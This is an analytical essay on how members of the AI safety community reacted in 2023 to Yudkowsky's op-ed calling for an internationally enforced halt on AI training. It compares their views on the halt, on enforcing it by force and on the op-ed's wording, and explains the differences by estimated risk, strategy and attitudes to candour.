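Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the head of OpenAI had signed it, two months after the op-ed. He could do so because the statement proposed no policy and put AI extinction alongside nuclear war, whereas Yudkowsky had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. But someone could sign the statement and still favour airstrikes, so the list of signatories doesn't show who disliked the enforcement passage.

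Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, supported a worldwide pause without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. Later in 2023, he wrote in *We're not ready* that there was a serious risk, above 10%, of AI transforming the world within a few years, and that protective measures couldn't realistically be ready by then. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote, though he was less sure about a partial pause. He had earlier argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety community hardly grew. We can't tell from his support for a pause whether he would have enforced one by bombing.

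PauseAI didn't exist when TIME published the op-ed. The head of its American branch later called "Pause NOW" the strongest and clearest message and thought that trying to time a pause perfectly made agreement harder. Liron Shapira, the PauseAI member who defended the enforcement passage in his 2026 debate, was speaking for himself.

Safety staff at AI companies did not react as a group. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who later became its head of mission alignment, condemned Yudkowsky on the day the op-ed appeared. According to *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, which collects his posts, he wrote that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point". He called the sentence about airstrikes a direct call for violence and said such calls had no place in AI safety. He also denied that Yudkowsky worked in the field.

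Richard Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI, told Achiam that he had fundamentally misunderstood how policy discussions work. Ngo argued that if a proposal for an international treaty counts as a call for individuals to act, then any opinion about international relations amounts to advocating murder. He added that Achiam was spreading the idea they both wanted to suppress, and asked him to stop. Achiam disagreed because he thought it mattered that Yudkowsky was also telling people that AI developers would kill their children.

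The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was spending that year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, and readers asked him to respond to the pause letter and the op-ed. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he summarised Yudkowsky's plan as a shutdown enforced "by military strikes on GPU farms if needed". The summary is accurate but leaves out the treaty, which mattered most to Ngo.

### Positions compared

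The table lists eleven people who took a position in 2023. A dash means the person's comments on the op-ed don't settle that point. The camps are approximate, especially for Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported a ban with qualifications.

| Person | Camp | A halt | Enforcing it by force | The wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Halt by governments | Worldwide and indefinite | Yes, even against nuclear powers | Defended it, then clarified the nuclear sentence | 29–31 March |
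| Bensinger | Halt by governments | For | Thought the policy was good | Frank and honest | 30–31 March |
| Greg Colbourn | Halt by governments | For | Only if diplomacy failed | "Very hard hitting and emotional" | 30 March–1 April |
| Mowshowitz | Halt by governments | For global limits on training | As a last resort | Would have cut two sentences | Spring |
| Thibodeau | Alignment research | Doubted that it would work | — | Would alienate people | 30 March |
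| Achiam | Company safety staff | — | Called it violence | No place in the field | 29 March |
| Ngo | Company safety staff | — | Defended treaties backed by force | — | Undated reply to Achiam |
| Daniel Eth | Policy specialist | — | After diplomacy and sanctions | — | 30–31 March |
| RobertM | Unclear | — | Roughly right at a 10–20% risk | Against writing for public relations | 30 March |
| justsaying | Lower p(doom) | For treaties | Against bombing nuclear powers | Praised its honesty | 30–31 March |
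| titotal | Lower p(doom) | — | Against threatening nuclear powers | Didn't mind him writing it | 30 March |

### Where camp predicts reaction

A person's strategic camp best predicts their views on force at the two ends of the debate. All four supporters of a halt accepted force as a last resort, while titotal and justsaying both opposed threatening or bombing nuclear powers. Some supporters also accepted force against their own country. When a LessWrong reader asked whether it would be right to bomb an American data center if the United States refused to join the halt, one American, who considered American AI researchers a bigger threat than Russia, said yes, even if many people died.

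However, this agreement is partly built into the definitions of the camps, because someone who wants governments to stop AI everywhere already accepts that governments should impose limits on people who disagree. It would be more impressive if camp predicted the reactions of company staff or policy specialists, but it doesn't. Achiam and Ngo worked for the same company and reached opposite conclusions about whether the passage called for violence. Eth was one of the proposal's most active defenders, although his work on policy might have led him to keep his distance from something so extreme.

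Strategic camp predicts views on the wording even less well. Mowshowitz wanted much the same treaty as Bensinger but would have left out the sentences that Bensinger admired for their frankness. A forum user called JWS defended the idea of strikes by pointing to Israel's raids on reactors, but worried about how Yudkowsky had written the piece, given the predictable backlash. JWS also wondered whether breaking the Overton window might be worth the backlash.

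Some people who rejected the policy were tolerant of the article. justsaying fiercely opposed the plan but appreciated Yudkowsky's honesty and consistency. titotal worried that such proposals would get everyone concerned about AI labelled fearmongers, but told RobertM that the problem was the proposals and that it was fine for Yudkowsky to write the article given his beliefs. Both objected to the policy because they thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the danger. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky was closer to the truth, so he had more reason to care whether the article persuaded anyone.

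Some people with a lower p(doom), such as Mowshowitz, didn't reject the treaty. Devin Kalish thought the proposal was "pretty fine", most clearly for someone who shared Yudkowsky's beliefs, but was bothered that Yudkowsky hadn't explained who would have the authority to enforce it. Kalish doubted that NATO could threaten China if NATO adopted the treaty, or that NATO and China could threaten Russia if both adopted it, and thought critics should concentrate on this point.

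### Risk, strategy and candour

p(doom) is the best single explanation of whether people thought airstrikes could be worth their cost. Achiam is an extreme case. He had put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at one in a million, though he thought longer-term risks were real. He had also written in 2021 that he counted himself among the people worried about existential risk, and that AI could be made safe with the practices other kinds of engineers use, such as identifying hazards and dealing with the worst ones first. Someone with those beliefs has almost no reason to risk a war over a data center.

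But a researcher's p(doom) depends partly on their views about strategy. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 40% chance of AI killing everyone if companies ignore safety research, and a 10% chance if they use it. If one expects companies to use it and the other expects them to ignore it, their p(doom)s will be 10% and 40%. A survey that asked only for p(doom) would make them appear to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about what companies will do.

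Thibodeau preferred alignment research to a long ban. Either his lower p(doom) or his greater trust in the AI organisations would explain this, and the two are hard to separate in his comment. Nick Laing made a related point about Yudkowsky, arguing that someone who thinks there is a 99% chance of doom on the current path can't be expected to suggest only better alignment strategies.

People's strategies matter most for their views on the article's reputational harm, since some strategies depend on the goodwill of AI developers and others don't. This fits Thibodeau's view, but it doesn't explain why Mowshowitz, who supported government limits, worried about giving opponents material for attacks.

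Different attitudes to candour explain some of the remaining differences. RobertM disliked the suggestion that people should "optimize for how others perceive us" instead of simply saying what they believe. Laing praised Yudkowsky's integrity in following his beliefs to their conclusion, although he thought many readers would strongly disagree with his p(doom). David Mathers replied that integrity of this kind could be "very bad and dangerous". He worried about what happens when the beliefs are mistaken, and wanted people with outlying estimates to act cautiously.

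Differences in p(doom), strategy and respect for honesty don't explain Achiam's dispute with Ngo very well, since two people could agree on all three and still read the passage differently. They were arguing about what kind of statement Yudkowsky had made. Ngo read it as a proposal to governments, backed by force as any law is. Achiam read it alongside the claim that AI researchers were about to kill everyone's children, and pictured an angry reader coming after a researcher.

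Views on a halt also depend on what people expect to lose by waiting. One LessWrong commenter estimated that between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people would die of ageing during a thirty-year ban, and argued that someone who thought only advanced AI could extend human life would see the ban as mass manslaughter. Another user pointed out that even a 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. On the lower estimate of deaths from ageing, and counting only people now alive, the ban would break even at a p(doom) of about 24%. This makes two very generous assumptions, that AI would otherwise end deaths from ageing at once and that the ban would remove the whole risk of extinction. Still, it shows how two people with the same p(doom) could disagree about a halt even before considering airstrikes.

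### Who is missing from the record

Most of these positions come from people who chose to comment on a forum within days of reading the op-ed. They were probably more interested in the subject, and more willing to argue in public, than the average member of the safety community. Employees of AI companies and people who advised governments also had professional reasons to keep quiet. The views of eleven people, several of them pseudonymous, are enough to show that a pattern has exceptions, but not to estimate how common each view was.

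The forum's votes are not a reliable measure of users' opinions, because users can vote separately on whether a comment deserves attention and whether they agree with it, but don't always keep the two apart. Wil Perkins's comment asking people not to share the article outside the community had a score of −8 when Vasco Grilo, who had upvoted it despite disagreeing with it, asked why others had downvoted it. Larks observed that comments with so many disagreement votes normally score much lower. In a later copy of the thread, the comment's score is +7.

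Readers also did not clearly favour one side. In that copy, Bensinger's first defence of the policy has 23 points, Mathers's reply that the policy is not treaty enforcement has 27, and Eth's answer to Mathers has 30. Readers may have voted for all three because they found them well argued.

Some of what people were reacting to is gone. Kalish mentioned a "quite bad and now deleted tweet" in which Yudkowsky argued that preventing AI was worth a nuclear war. Someone who saw that tweet before the op-ed might have read the sentence about nuclear exchange much less charitably, but in the surviving comments, people usually don't mention what else they had read.

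The camps are also simpler than many people's views. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a LessWrong writer who wanted less vilification of OpenAI complained that nobody could remember the writer's opinions because they didn't match those of any one group. The writer listed several together so readers wouldn't assume supporting one thing meant opposing another. People also change camps. In *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, part of an October 2025 discussion, someone who had mostly done alignment research for three and a half years described switching to a different plan, but still wanted to understand how the optimists reached such a low p(doom) when companies were racing each other and had little time for safety.
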